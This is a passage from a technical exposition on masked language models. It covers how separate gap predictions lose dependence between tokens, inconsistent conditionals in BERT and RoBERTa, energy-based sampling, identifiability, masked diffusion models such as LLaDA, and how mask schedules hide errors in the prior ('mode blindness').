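For Othello, the researchers assigned random labels to boards, trained models further on a few labelled games and examined how they labelled the rest. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was no better than one that started untrained at giving the same label to games that reached the same board, and it was worse at giving different boards different labels. It tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same legal moves. A model trained further to predict the board itself often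 got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

The two Othello boards correspond to the contexts "1, 0" and "0, 1" because they allow the same moves now but will usually differ in the moves they allow later.

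## What masked prediction leaves undetermined when words are predicted separately

A causal model's predictions multiply to give the probability of a whole text, but a masked model's predictions do not combine in this way when a text has more than one gap. The masked loss, which *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes with one term per hidden token, in effect gives those tokens, taken together, the probability

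$$p_\theta(x_M\mid\tilde x)=\prod_{i\in M}p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde x)$$

*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) points out that predicting hidden tokens separately assumes they are independent given the visible ones, which is false for natural language. Suppose the two gaps in "She moved to ___ ___" hide either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The best separate predictions are 50% "New" and 50% "Los" for the first gap, and 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles" for the second. Multiplying them gives "New Angeles" a probability of 25%.

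### Two gaps in one text

The dependence is subtler in the cooking and chemistry corpus, where words are connected only by their shared topic. If only the first word of a three-word text is visible, and it is "pan", the posterior probability that the topic is cooking is 5/6. The best prediction for each gap therefore gives "pan" a probability of 0.433 and "acid" 0.167.

| Hidden pair after "pan" | Product of separate predictions | True probability |
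|---|---|---|
| pan pan | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| pan acid | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| acid pan | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| acid acid | 0.028 | 0.050 |

Each gap's prediction is correct on its own, but multiplying the predictions treats the topic as if the writer had drawn it again for each gap. This makes mixed pairs too likely and matching pairs too unlikely. Pairs that include "salt" still get the right probability because that word is equally common in both topics. Even the best possible separate predictions give a loss on these two gaps that is 0.016 nats higher than the entropy of the pair. This difference is the mutual information between the hidden words, given the visible one.

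A causal model has no such difference. It assigns "pan" a probability of 0.433 as the second word. With two pans in its context, its posterior is 25/26, and it assigns "pan" a probability of 0.485 as the third word. The product is 0.210, the correct joint probability.

The masked model has the advantage when there are visible words on both sides of a gap. For "pan ___ pan", it infers the topic from both pans, with a posterior of 25/26, while a causal model predicting the same word sees only the first "pan" and has a posterior of 5/6. Over all three-word texts, seeing the last word as well as the first lowers the best possible loss on the middle word from 1.052 to 1.028 nats. Masked prediction lets the model use more evidence about the topic for each token, but it does not score the dependence between hidden tokens.

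One can recover that dependence by filling the gaps in turn. A masked model that has learned the right predictions for "pan ___ ___" and "pan pan ___" supplies the two factors whose product is 0.210. Filling all the gaps in one step is faster but loses the dependence. Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, show that a transformer filling the gaps in one step can only choose independently at each position, so it cannot efficiently sample even simple distributions with strong correlations. In their experiments it tended to "stutter", which they attribute to this limitation. It did well at machine translation, where even a single step often gave a reasonable result. A source sentence leaves fewer options open than most writing tasks do, so less dependence is lost.

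### When conditionals determine the joint distribution

A conditional is the distribution of some tokens given others, and the joint distribution gives the probability of whole sequences. If every sequence has a positive probability, the exact single-gap conditionals determine the joint distribution, by a result called the Hammersley-Clifford-Besag theorem. *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for any two sequences $x$ and $y$:

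$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y_{i+1},\dots,y_n)}{p(y_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y_{i+1},\dots,y_n)}$$

The formula turns $y$ into $x$ one token at a time. To compare "pan pan" with "acid acid" after a visible "pan", we start from "acid acid" and change its first word. The context is "pan ___ acid", where the evidence cancels out and "pan" and "acid" are equally likely, so the ratio is 1. We then change the second word in the context "pan pan ___", where the probabilities of "pan" and "acid" are 0.485 and 0.115, a ratio of 4.2. The product of the two ratios is 4.2, which equals 0.210 divided by 0.050. The separate predictions from "pan ___ ___" give a ratio of 6.8 instead.

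The condition that every sequence has a positive probability matters. If every text consisted entirely of pans or entirely of acids, one visible word would determine all the others, and the single-gap conditionals would be the same whether pan texts made up 1% of the corpus or 99%. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, call a near-optimal masked predictor that gets such proportions wrong "mode blind", and stress that a predictor can be mode blind even when all its conditionals come from a single joint distribution.

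Statisticians have trained models on conditionals since the 1970s. For many models, the probability of a whole sequence requires a sum over all possible sequences, which is too expensive to compute. Besag's pseudolikelihood (1975) replaces that probability with a product of conditionals, one for each variable given all the others:

$$\text{PL}(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

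where $x_{\setminus i}$ is everything except $x_i$. According to *Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012), maximising it recovers the exact distribution in the limit of infinite data, provided that the family of models contains that distribution.

The negative logarithm of this product resembles BERT's loss when one token is masked at a time. But in Besag's method, a single formula for the joint distribution yields every conditional, so the conditionals are always consistent. The same is true of the generalisation that Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues analyse, which scores a block of hidden tokens jointly and becomes maximum likelihood when the block is the whole text. They can therefore bound the error in the joint distribution in terms of the error in the conditionals. BERT has no formula for the joint distribution. It computes a separate output for each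 masked input, and nothing in its architecture ensures that these outputs are conditionals of a single joint distribution.

### A contradiction between two words

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, give a small example of conditionals that do not fit together. Using "pan" and "acid" for their two symbols, suppose a model makes these predictions for two-word texts:

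- If the second word is visible, the first word matches it with a probability of 0.99.
- If the first word is visible, the second is equally likely to be "pan" or "acid".

We can compare "pan pan" with "acid acid" by changing one word at a time. If we go through "acid pan", the first prediction makes "pan pan" 99 times as likely as "acid pan", and the second makes "acid pan" as likely as "acid acid", so "pan pan" is 99 times as likely as "acid acid". If we go through "pan acid", the second prediction makes "pan pan" as likely as "pan acid", and the first makes "acid acid" 99 times as likely as "pan acid", so "acid acid" is 99 times as likely as "pan pan". No joint distribution can have both ratios.

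Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain how single-gap predictions can be inconsistent by counting free parameters. For sequences of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free parameters. The single-gap conditionals have $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$, which is nearly $L$ times as many. In the two-word example, the conditionals have four and the joint distribution has three. A causal model's next-token predictions have exactly $V^L-1$, so they always define a joint distribution, even before training.

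A masked model at the optimum would be consistent, because the true conditionals all come from the true distribution of texts. *CONTESTS* (2024) notes that conditionals would also be consistent if they were all estimated by counting a single collection of word sequences. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one of the learned conditionals is wrong, but a consistent model could still describe the wrong distribution.

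### How inconsistent trained models are

Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa with sets of four word pairs. For the sentence "Brown cats are the most common type of pets in America", the pairs were "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Changing one word at a time gives two routes from "Brown cats" to "White dogs", which together involve eight conditional probabilities. In a consistent model, any seven of these determine the eighth, so the researchers calculated the eighth from the others and compared it with RoBERTa's output.

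Across 7,431 such sets, the logarithms of the two values differed by an average of 0.836 for RoBERTa base and 0.792 for RoBERTa large, so one value was typically more than twice the other. However, the calculation combines the errors in all eight probabilities. If these errors were independent and roughly normal, a typical error of about 0.37 in each log probability, or a factor of 1.45, would produce the base model's result. The researchers describe their automatic method of choosing the word pairs as "somewhat unprincipled" and expect that other choices would change the figures somewhat.

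Their other experiments concern T5 and UL2, which learn to fill in hidden stretches of several tokens, writing each stretch from left to right. Such a model can answer a multiple-choice question by completing a gap placed after it. The last few words of the question, or stretches elsewhere in it, can also be hidden and supplied as part of the completion instead. The model has the same words available each time, so a consistent model would give the same answer probabilities. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, two such arrangements led the 20-billion-parameter UL2 to different answers 14% of the time on average. Accuracy often improved when the researchers tried up to ten arrangements and kept the answer with the highest probability in any of them. The separate conditionals evidently contained some information that no single one captured.

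### Building a joint distribution from BERT

Torroba Hennigen and Kim asked which joint distribution best represents what BERT has learned. They hid two tokens in each of 1,000 sentences from an inference dataset and 1,000 from a summarisation dataset, and compared four ways to build a distribution over the pair:

- multiplying the predictions BERT makes when both tokens are hidden
- scoring each possible pair by the product of its two single-gap predictions, then rescaling the scores to sum to one
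- applying the Hammersley-Clifford-Besag formula to the single-gap predictions
- searching for the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to BERT's single-gap predictions, with an algorithm due to Arnold and Gokhale

The table gives the perplexity for hidden tokens that were next to each other. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

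| Method | Inference, BERT-base | Summaries, BERT-base | Inference, BERT-large | Summaries, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 74.7 | 39.3 | 104.1 | 103.9 |
| Rescaled product | 126.1 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 36.7 |
| Besag's formula | 589.0 | 174.3 | 458.3 | 164.2 |
| Closest joint distribution | 21.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

If BERT's single-gap predictions had been consistent, both methods would have recovered the one distribution that fits those predictions, and the last two rows would have been identical. Instead, Besag's formula did worst everywhere. It multiplies ratios of probabilities, so errors in unlikely contexts can greatly affect the result.

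On the inference sentences with BERT-base, the closest joint distribution did better than separate predictions by 1.24 nats per token, compared with 0.008 in the toy corpus. Some of this improvement may be due to BERT's difficulty in predicting a token when its neighbour is also hidden, rather than to the independence assumption. When the two positions were chosen at random, they were usually further apart, and the perplexities were much closer, at 19.0 and 12.7.

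The fitted distribution sometimes also predicted single gaps better than BERT. With adjacent pairs and BERT-base, its single-gap perplexity was 13.3 against BERT's 13.8 on the inference sentences, but slightly worse on the summaries, at 5.3 against 4.9. Forcing the conditionals to agree can therefore correct some of their errors. But the method is not a practical substitute for a causal model, because each pair took more than 28,000 runs of BERT and whole sentences are infeasible.

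### Treating a masked model as an energy function

Goyal and colleagues tried to obtain a distribution over whole sentences. An energy-based model gives each sequence $X$ a number $E(X)$, its energy, and makes low-energy sequences more probable:

$$p(X)=\frac{e^{-E(X)}}{\sum_{X'}e^{-E(X')}}$$

They considered two energies, both computed by hiding each token of a sentence in turn and running the masked model on the result. One is minus the sum of the original tokens' scores before the softmax, and the other is minus the sum of their log probabilities.

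Wang and Cho had argued in 2019 that BERT's training maximises the pseudolikelihood of a model like this. Goyal and colleagues show why that is wrong for the energy built from raw scores. If we replace one word in a sentence, the model's scores for all the other words change too, because the replaced word is part of their context. The energy's true conditional for that word has to include those changes, whereas BERT's prediction uses only the scores at the gap. (Wang and Cho corrected the point in an erratum.)

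The difference matters for generating text. Gibbs sampling repeatedly hides one token and replaces it with a draw from its conditional. This produces samples from the joint distribution if the conditionals have one in common, but BERT's need not. Goyal and colleagues therefore used BERT's prediction only to propose a new token. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm then accepts the change from $X$ to $X'$ with probability

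$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{e^{-E(X')}\,q(X\mid X')}{e^{-E(X)}\,q(X'\mid X)}\right)$$

where $q(X'\mid X)$ is the probability of proposing $X'$ from $X$. The correction makes the samples follow the chosen energy in the long run, even if the proposals are inconsistent.

With a masked model for German-to-English translation, this method reached an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 24.74. Gibbs sampling scored 9.03 and got worse the longer it ran. Restricting both methods to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 80%, raised the scores to 27.23 for this method and 23.55 for Gibbs sampling. But Gibbs sampling then changed a token in only 6% of its steps, down from 36%, so it hardly explored other sentences. For text that BERT-base generated from scratch, GPT-2's perplexity was 125 with the raw-score energy and 296 with Gibbs sampling.

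Goyal and colleagues conclude that masked training implicitly trains an energy-based model of whole sequences. Their results do show that a masked model's scores contain useful information about entire sentences. But the two energies define different distributions, and the researchers had to choose between them because the training loss doesn't determine which to use. The two performed similarly on translation, but the raw-score energy was clearly better for open-ended text.

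### Which prediction tasks identify a hidden Markov model

Even exact conditionals may leave the source of a text undetermined if there are too few of them. In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked whether the best possible predictor for a given task determines the parameters of a hidden Markov model, which are the probabilities of moving between hidden states and the probabilities of each token in each state. Renaming the states does not count as a difference. They assumed that all states are equally common in the long run and that each matrix of probabilities has rank equal to the number of states.

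Predicting one token from the token before it is not enough. Two versions of the toy corpus show the problem:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the topic changes between words | 0 | 0.18 |
| Probability of "pan" in cooking | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "pan" in chemistry | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Posterior that the word "pan" is from cooking | 0.833 | 0.917 |
| Posterior that the next word is from cooking | 0.833 | 0.767 |
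| Probability that the next word is "pan" | 0.433 | 0.433 |

"Acid" has the reverse of the probabilities for "pan", and "salt" stays at 0.4. In corpus B, each word is stronger evidence about its own topic, but the topic is less likely to last until the next word. These two effects cancel exactly after "pan", "acid" and "salt", so a perfect predictor for this task could be inferring either set of posteriors.

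With two topics, also predicting the word after next resolves the ambiguity, because the probability that this word is "pan" is 0.433 in corpus A and 0.385 in corpus B. Liu, Hsu and colleagues prove that adding such tasks does not always work, using a counterexample with three hidden states and four tokens. Two different sources give identical predictions for the second token from the first, the third from the first, and the first from either the second or the third. Yet the chance of moving from the first state to the second is 0.358 in one source and 0.305 in the other.

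In the counterexample, all tokens are equally common overall. If $O$ is the matrix of token probabilities and $T$ the symmetric matrix of transition probabilities, the predictions then depend only on the products $OTO^\top$ and $OT^2O^\top$. A rotation $R$ whose rows and columns each sum to one gives a new pair, $OR$ and $R^\top TR$, with the same two products, because $RR^\top$ is the identity. If the rotation is small enough, all the new entries are still valid probabilities.

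Predicting two tokens jointly from a third identifies the source, whichever of three consecutive tokens is visible. The predictions then form a three-way table instead of a matrix. A matrix generally has many factorisations, but a three-way table splits into its components in only one way if it meets a condition due to Kruskal. The non-degeneracy assumptions guarantee that condition here. When two tokens are hidden, BERT's loss scores each one separately, which gives only the pairwise information that was not enough to identify the source in the counterexample.

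This negative result does not carry over directly to BERT, because all of these tasks have a single visible token, while BERT also learns from examples in which most tokens are visible. Multiplying the exact prediction of the second token from the first by the exact prediction of the third from the first two gives the joint prediction that identifies the source. Whether the source can be identified therefore depends on which combinations of visible and hidden tokens training includes. Liu, Hsu and colleagues leave open how the answer changes with more visible or hidden tokens.

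The distance between tokens also matters. If text switched between two topics with a probability of 0.1 at each word, words two places apart would share a topic 82% of the time. The figure would be the same with a probability of 0.9, because two switches restore the original topic. Predicting only words two places apart therefore cannot distinguish these sources. The type of data matters too. If each state produces points normally distributed around its own centre, predicting one observation from the previous one is enough to identify the source, provided that the spread is known and the centres are equally far from the origin. The posterior then varies with the point's exact position, which gives much more information about the centres than a discrete token could.

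### Dimensions used only for the mask symbol

BERT's word-prediction loss directly constrains representations only at the positions it scores. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text, about 880 positions hold ordinary tokens, and only about 30 of those count towards the loss. At the rest, the last-layer vector has no effect on any word prediction. Yet after training, people mostly read the representations of ordinary tokens like these, which training shaped mainly indirectly.

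Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, found that masked language models leave part of their representation space unused on text without mask symbols. They ran the 12-layer base version of RoBERTa on about 5 million tokens, once with 15% of them masked and once with none. For each layer, they counted how many directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance in its 768-number vectors. Fewer directions were generally needed without mask symbols, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

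Meng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. At the input, the vectors for mask symbols differ only in their information about position. By the last layer, they must spread over many directions to produce many different predictions. Attention forms weighted averages of the vectors at different positions, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. Meng and colleagues prove that if the mask vectors always stayed within the directions used by ordinary tokens, both sets of vectors would shrink towards a single direction. In at least one layer, the mask vectors must therefore use directions that ordinary tokens do not. However, the proof leaves out the small network in each layer and the connection that adds a layer's output to its input. Both can also prevent this collapse in a real transformer, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

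Using fewer directions doesn't necessarily mean that a vector lacks useful information. The vector at a visible word may have less to encode than the vector at a gap, which has to encode a range of possible words. To find out whether the unused directions matter, Meng and colleagues trained MAE-LM, a model whose main network never receives mask symbols. A small additional network, discarded after training, takes the main network's output, adds the mask symbols and makes the predictions.

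MAE-LM used about as many directions on ordinary text as RoBERTa did on masked text. After further training on each task, it averaged 86.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. On the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, it answered 81.1% of questions exactly right, compared with 78.3% for RoBERTa. Adding the extra network while keeping the mask symbols in the main network gave a GLUE average of 85.1, so the extra network alone does not explain the improvement. Replacing the mask symbols with random words also gave 85.1. Random words don't require the model to reserve directions for a special symbol, but they give it false evidence about the missing words.

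## How much is masked, and what that determines

Every masked model needs a mask schedule, the rule for how many tokens, and which ones, to hide at each training step. BERT hides about 15% of every text, so each prediction in a 512-token text can use more than 400 visible tokens. The schedule affects what the model can learn as well as how hard the task is. If it covers every possible number of hidden tokens, the training loss can score the probability of the whole text, as a causal model's loss does, even if the model still predicts each hidden token separately. The loss barely tests some facts about the corpus, including how common each kind of text is, when the schedule always leaves most tokens visible.

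### Adding up the scores for every number of gaps

Filling gaps one at a time recovers the joint probability of a text, and the order of filling doesn't matter as long as all the predictions come from one joint distribution. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ possible orders, and each gives the same $\log p(x)$, so their average does too. Now take the moment in each order when $m$ tokens are still hidden. Across all the orders, every set of $m$ positions is equally likely to be the hidden set, and each position in it is equally likely to come next. Writing $M$ for the hidden set, this gives

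$$\log p(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{|M|=m}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M})\right]$$

Each term is the average score of an ordinary masked model that hides exactly $m$ tokens. Moreno-Muñoz, Recasens and Hauberg (2023) proved this identity in *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood*. When the model has a latent variable, the left side is the log marginal likelihood, because $p(x)$ averages over that variable's possible values.

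The three-word text "pan pan acid" from the cooking and chemistry corpus has a probability of ½ × 0.025 + ½ × 0.005 = 0.015, and its negative logarithm is 4.200. The table gives a perfect masked model's loss on the same text, averaged over all masks of each size.

| Words hidden | Words visible | Average loss per hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.522 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.473 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Total | | 4.200 |

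The three losses add up to the negative log probability of the text, apart from rounding. When two words are hidden, the model scores each separately and misses the dependence between them, but the row with one word hidden makes up for this.

The log marginal likelihood is a sum with one term for each mask size, and a fixed masking rate covers only one of those terms. In a text of 512 tokens, hiding 15% means hiding 76, which gives one term out of 512. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues accept that this makes the masked loss a biased estimate of the marginal likelihood, but they argue that training on it still maximises that likelihood. Their main test used probabilistic principal component analysis, which models data as a linear function of a few latent numbers plus Gaussian noise and has an exact formula for the marginal likelihood. For one data set, the true log marginal likelihood was −60.34.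 The masked scores added up to −60.44 on average with one random mask of each size, and to −60.34 with a hundred of each size. When the researchers fixed the masking rate at 20%, the training score settled at a different value, but the model's true marginal likelihood still rose to its maximum.

This is less surprising for a Gaussian model than it would be for text. A Gaussian's mean and covariance affect the prediction of each number even when most of the others are visible, so masking at a fixed rate still gives evidence about all of these parameters. The same is not true of the proportions of different kinds of text, as the cooking and chemistry corpus will show.

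The evidence from BERT is also indirect. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues added up BERT's scores for masking rates from 1% to 99% on four data sets. On one of them, the total rose from about −5,245 for an untrained network to −1,716 for the trained one. Training with 15% of tokens masked therefore improved predictions at other rates, although they remained poor when most tokens were hidden. Neither total is a true log likelihood, since BERT's predictions do not come from a single joint distribution.

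### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model is a masked model whose training covers the whole range of masking rates. For LLaDA, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, drew a rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each text, hid each token with probability $t$, and used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M})\right]$$

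The factor $1/t$ supplies the right weights. Averaged over all rates, the total weight on masks that hide exactly $m$ of the $D$ tokens is

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{t}\binom{D}{m}t^m(1-t)^{D-m}\,dt=\frac{1}{m}$$

which is the weight that the sum over mask sizes requires. If the network's predictions came from one joint distribution, $\mathcal{L}$ would equal the average negative log probability of a text.

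A real network's predictions can contradict one another, so different filling orders may give the same text different probabilities. Suppose the model generates text by choosing an order at random and filling one gap at a time. The probability of a text is then the average, over all orders, of the product of the individual predictions. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

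$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]\le\mathcal{L}$$

Lowering the loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, which a causal model minimises directly. BERT's loss gives no such bound because it covers only one masking rate.

LLaDA generates text starting from a sequence of only mask symbols. It predicts every token at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. In principle, the predictions to mask again should be chosen at random. Nie and colleagues also used a rule that masks the least confident predictions, and text generated with this rule does not follow the distribution in the bound.

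The first LLaDA had 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on the academic test MMLU, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, a causal model trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and Llama 3 scored 57.6. Earlier work had estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as causal training to reach the same likelihood. The LLaDA researchers respond that this estimate compares a bound on the diffusion model's likelihood with the causal model's exact likelihood, and that likelihood is only an indirect guide to performance on tasks.

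*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) converted existing causal models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters to masked prediction. Its method divides a text into blocks, handles the blocks from left to right and uses masked prediction inside each one. With a block size of one token, this is an ordinary causal model. The researchers gradually raised the block size to 4,096 tokens, the whole training sequence, and then reduced it to make text generation faster. In the paper's own tests, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18, compared with 73.60 for the causal model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 72.15 for Ling-flash-2.0, a causal model from the same starting point. These scores are weak evidence of what masked training can learn unaided, because the model started with knowledge from causal training.

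Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, instead trained iLLaDA from scratch, with 8 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens and the same loss as the first LLaDA. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9 on eight tests, compared with 51.1 for LLaDA and 63.3 for the causal Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the 0.6-point lead over Qwen2.5 comes from replacing the likelihood bound, when choosing among multiple-choice answers, with a score computed by revealing the most confident token first. Using the bound on the two tests for which the researchers report both scores would cut the lead to about 0.3 points. After instruction training, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 and Qwen2.5 77.1, a gap that Nie and colleagues attribute largely to Qwen's additional reinforcement learning. They did not train a causal model on the same data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of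 the training objective.

When fine-tuning LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues excluded very low and very high masking rates to make training more stable. They reason that predicting a few missing tokens is trivial, and that predicting nearly all of them amounts to "simply learning data marginals". But a model can learn some things, including the overall proportions of different kinds of text, only when it sees very little context.

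### A wrong prior that long contexts conceal

Suppose a model of the cooking and chemistry corpus has the correct word probabilities for each topic but puts the share of cooking texts at 90% instead of the true 50%. With no context, it gives "pan" a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.30. After four occurrences of "pan", it gives 0.4999 instead of 0.4994.

The wrong prior multiplies the odds of cooking by nine in every context. After four pans, the correct odds are 625 to 1 and the model's are 5,625 to 1, but cooking is nearly certain under both. The excess loss on the next word falls from 0.100 nats with no context to 0.000002 nats after four pans. Cai and Shi describe this effect as mode blindness.

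Their explanation starts from the chain rule for KL divergence. Let $p$ be the true distribution of texts and $q$ the model's, and divide each text into visible tokens $x_V$ and hidden tokens $x_M$. Then

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\text{KL}\big(p(x_V)\,\|\,q(x_V)\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(x_M\mid x_V)\,\|\,q(x_M\mid x_V)\big)\Big]$$

Masked training scores only the last term. The first measures how badly the model would have predicted the visible tokens, which nobody asked it to predict. If two distributions differ only in the proportion of one kind of text, $w$ in the data and $\lambda$ in the model, and a whole text always reveals its kind, the left side is

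$$\text{kl}(w\,\|\,\lambda)=w\log\frac{w}{\lambda}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\lambda}$$

For proportions of 0.5 and 0.9, this is 0.511 nats. The table shows how it divides between visible and hidden words in a cooking or chemistry text long enough to make its topic clear.

| Words visible | Mismatch in the visible words (nats) | Mismatch left in the hidden words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
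| 1 | 0.100 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.213 |
| 8 | 0.417 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.490 | 0.020 |

If a schedule hides 15% of a 1,000-word text, 850 words remain visible and the mismatch in the hidden words is less than 10⁻⁶⁰ nats, which is too small for any practical training run to detect.

The same table shows why a causal model does not lose this signal. It predicts the first word with no context, the second from one word, and so on, so its loss includes the column that masked training leaves out. The wrong prior adds 0.100 nats to its loss on the first word and 0.490 nats over the first 16. Cai and Shi do not analyse causal models, but this follows from the chain rule. The signal is faint, because the full 0.511 nats adds only about 0.0005 nats per word to the average loss on a 1,000-word text. But every text in the corpus contributes to it, and the total per text doesn't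 shrink as texts get longer. The wrong prior would add the same 0.511 nats to the loss of a masked diffusion model with consistent predictions and the full range of masking rates, since that loss also adds up to the negative log probability of the text.

A wrong prior would hardly affect someone who runs BERT on complete documents, because the words in the document outweigh the prior. But it would distort text generated without any starting text, judgements based on a few words, and comparisons between the probabilities of a cooking text and a chemistry text.

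### How quickly the signal disappears

Cai and Shi prove an exponential bound for data whose kinds are easy to tell apart. Each kind must make up at least a fraction $c_0$ of the data. They also assume that $v$ visible tokens leave the wrong kind with a posterior of at most $e^{-\kappa v}$, except in a fraction of contexts no larger than $e^{-c_1v}$, once $v$ is large enough. Let $c$ be the smaller of $\kappa$ and $c_1$. Then for every $\lambda$ between $c_0/2$ and $1-c_0/2$,

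$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;\frac{6}{c_0^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-cv}\big]$$

where the average is over the mask schedule, which must always leave enough tokens visible for the assumption to hold. For two equally common kinds the constant is 24. If $c$ were 0.1, the excess would be at most 0.0011 nats with 100 visible tokens and 0.00000005 with 200. Meanwhile, the total-variation distance between the true distribution of texts and the model's is $|w-\lambda|$, whatever the schedule. This also limits guarantees like those of Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, which convert errors in the conditionals into a bound on the error in the joint distribution. For such data, the conversion factor grows at least exponentially with the number of visible tokens.

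A second result needs no assumption about how quickly context settles the matter. Let $\beta$ be the posterior probability of the first kind given the visible tokens, and define the residual uncertainty as $U=\mathbb{E}[\beta(1-\beta)]$, averaged over contexts and masks. It is zero if the visible tokens always reveal the kind of text. For $\lambda$ close to $w$,

$$\text{excess risk}\approx\frac{U}{w(1-w)}\,\text{kl}(w\,\|\,\lambda)$$

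When $w$ is 0.5 and nothing is visible, $U$ is 0.25 and the loss reflects the full mismatch. With these proportions, the excess should be about four times $U\,\text{kl}(w\|\lambda)$. Cai and Shi's exact calculations on simulated data gave ratios between 4.000 and 4.408, even with $\lambda$ as far from $w$ as 0.25 and 0.75.

A model can therefore learn the proportions from the loss only when the mask leaves the kind of text uncertain, and common schedules vary very widely in how often they use such masks. The figures below were calculated for a text of 512 tokens, using the formulas in Cai and Shi's appendix.

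| Schedule | Chance that at most one token is visible |
|---|---|
| Rate uniform between 0 and 1, as in LLaDA | 0.4% |
| Rate uniform between 0 and 0.9 | about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Each token hidden independently with probability 0.15 | about 10⁻⁴¹⁸ |
| Exactly 15% of tokens hidden | 0 |

Cutting off the highest masking rates therefore removes nearly all the evidence about proportions from a long text. Neither paper tests whether the cut-off does this to LLaDA2.0. There are two reasons to expect less damage there. Bie and colleagues describe the cut-off only for fine-tuning, after the model has learnt from causal and masked training on ordinary text, and the user's prompt is always visible during fine-tuning.

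Hiding the entire text some of the time gives the strongest guarantee. If the schedule hides everything with probability $\pi_0$, the total-variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one is at most $\sqrt{e/(2\pi_0)}$, where $e$ is the excess risk. For example, if 1% of masks hide everything and the excess risk is 0.0001 nats, the bound is 0.07. The guarantee covers every kind of error in the distribution, and Cai and Shi prove that no schedule without full masks can give such a guarantee for all possible data.

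It depends, however, on a loss that scores all the hidden tokens jointly, whereas BERT-style losses score them separately. On a fully hidden text, a model that drew every word independently with probabilities of 0.4 for "salt" and 0.3 each for "pan" and "acid" would then have no excess loss, despite capturing nothing about topics. The loss used for LLaDA would still penalize that model, because it includes terms with some words visible. Mode blindness also carries over to separate scoring, with a bound at most $D$ times as large.

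The formula with $U$ applies only when there are two kinds of text. Suppose there are three equally common kinds, and the visible tokens always distinguish the third from the others but never the first from the second. A model that assigned these kinds proportions of 25%, 25% and 50% would make exactly the right predictions for the hidden tokens, even though plenty of uncertainty about the kind of text would remain.

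### An experiment with one trainable number

Cai and Shi tested how the schedule affects the speed of learning on artificial sequences of 63 symbols, each plus or minus. The sequences were of two equally common kinds. Each symbol was a plus with probability 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. Cai and Shi discarded sequences in which the less likely symbol had the majority, so a complete sequence always identified its kind. The model had the correct value for everything from the start except the share of one kind, which started at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Gradient descent adjusted only that number.

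Near the optimum, the number of steps needed to halve the error should be

$$t_{1/2}\approx\frac{\log 2}{\eta\,U}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, here 0.1. One visible symbol leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two kinds, so its residual uncertainty is 0.09. If 10% of masks leave one symbol visible and the rest leave 31, which contribute almost nothing, the average is 0.009 and the predicted half-time is 0.693 / 0.0009 = 770 steps. The table compares predictions like this with training on exact gradients and with ordinary training on random samples, for which it gives the median of five runs.

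| Schedule | Predicted steps | Exact gradients | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 31 symbols visible | 1.11 billion | more than 100,000 | more than 100,000 |
| 0.3% of masks leave one visible | 25,700 | 25,900 | 26,800 |
| 3% of masks leave none visible | 924 | 945 | 1,000 |
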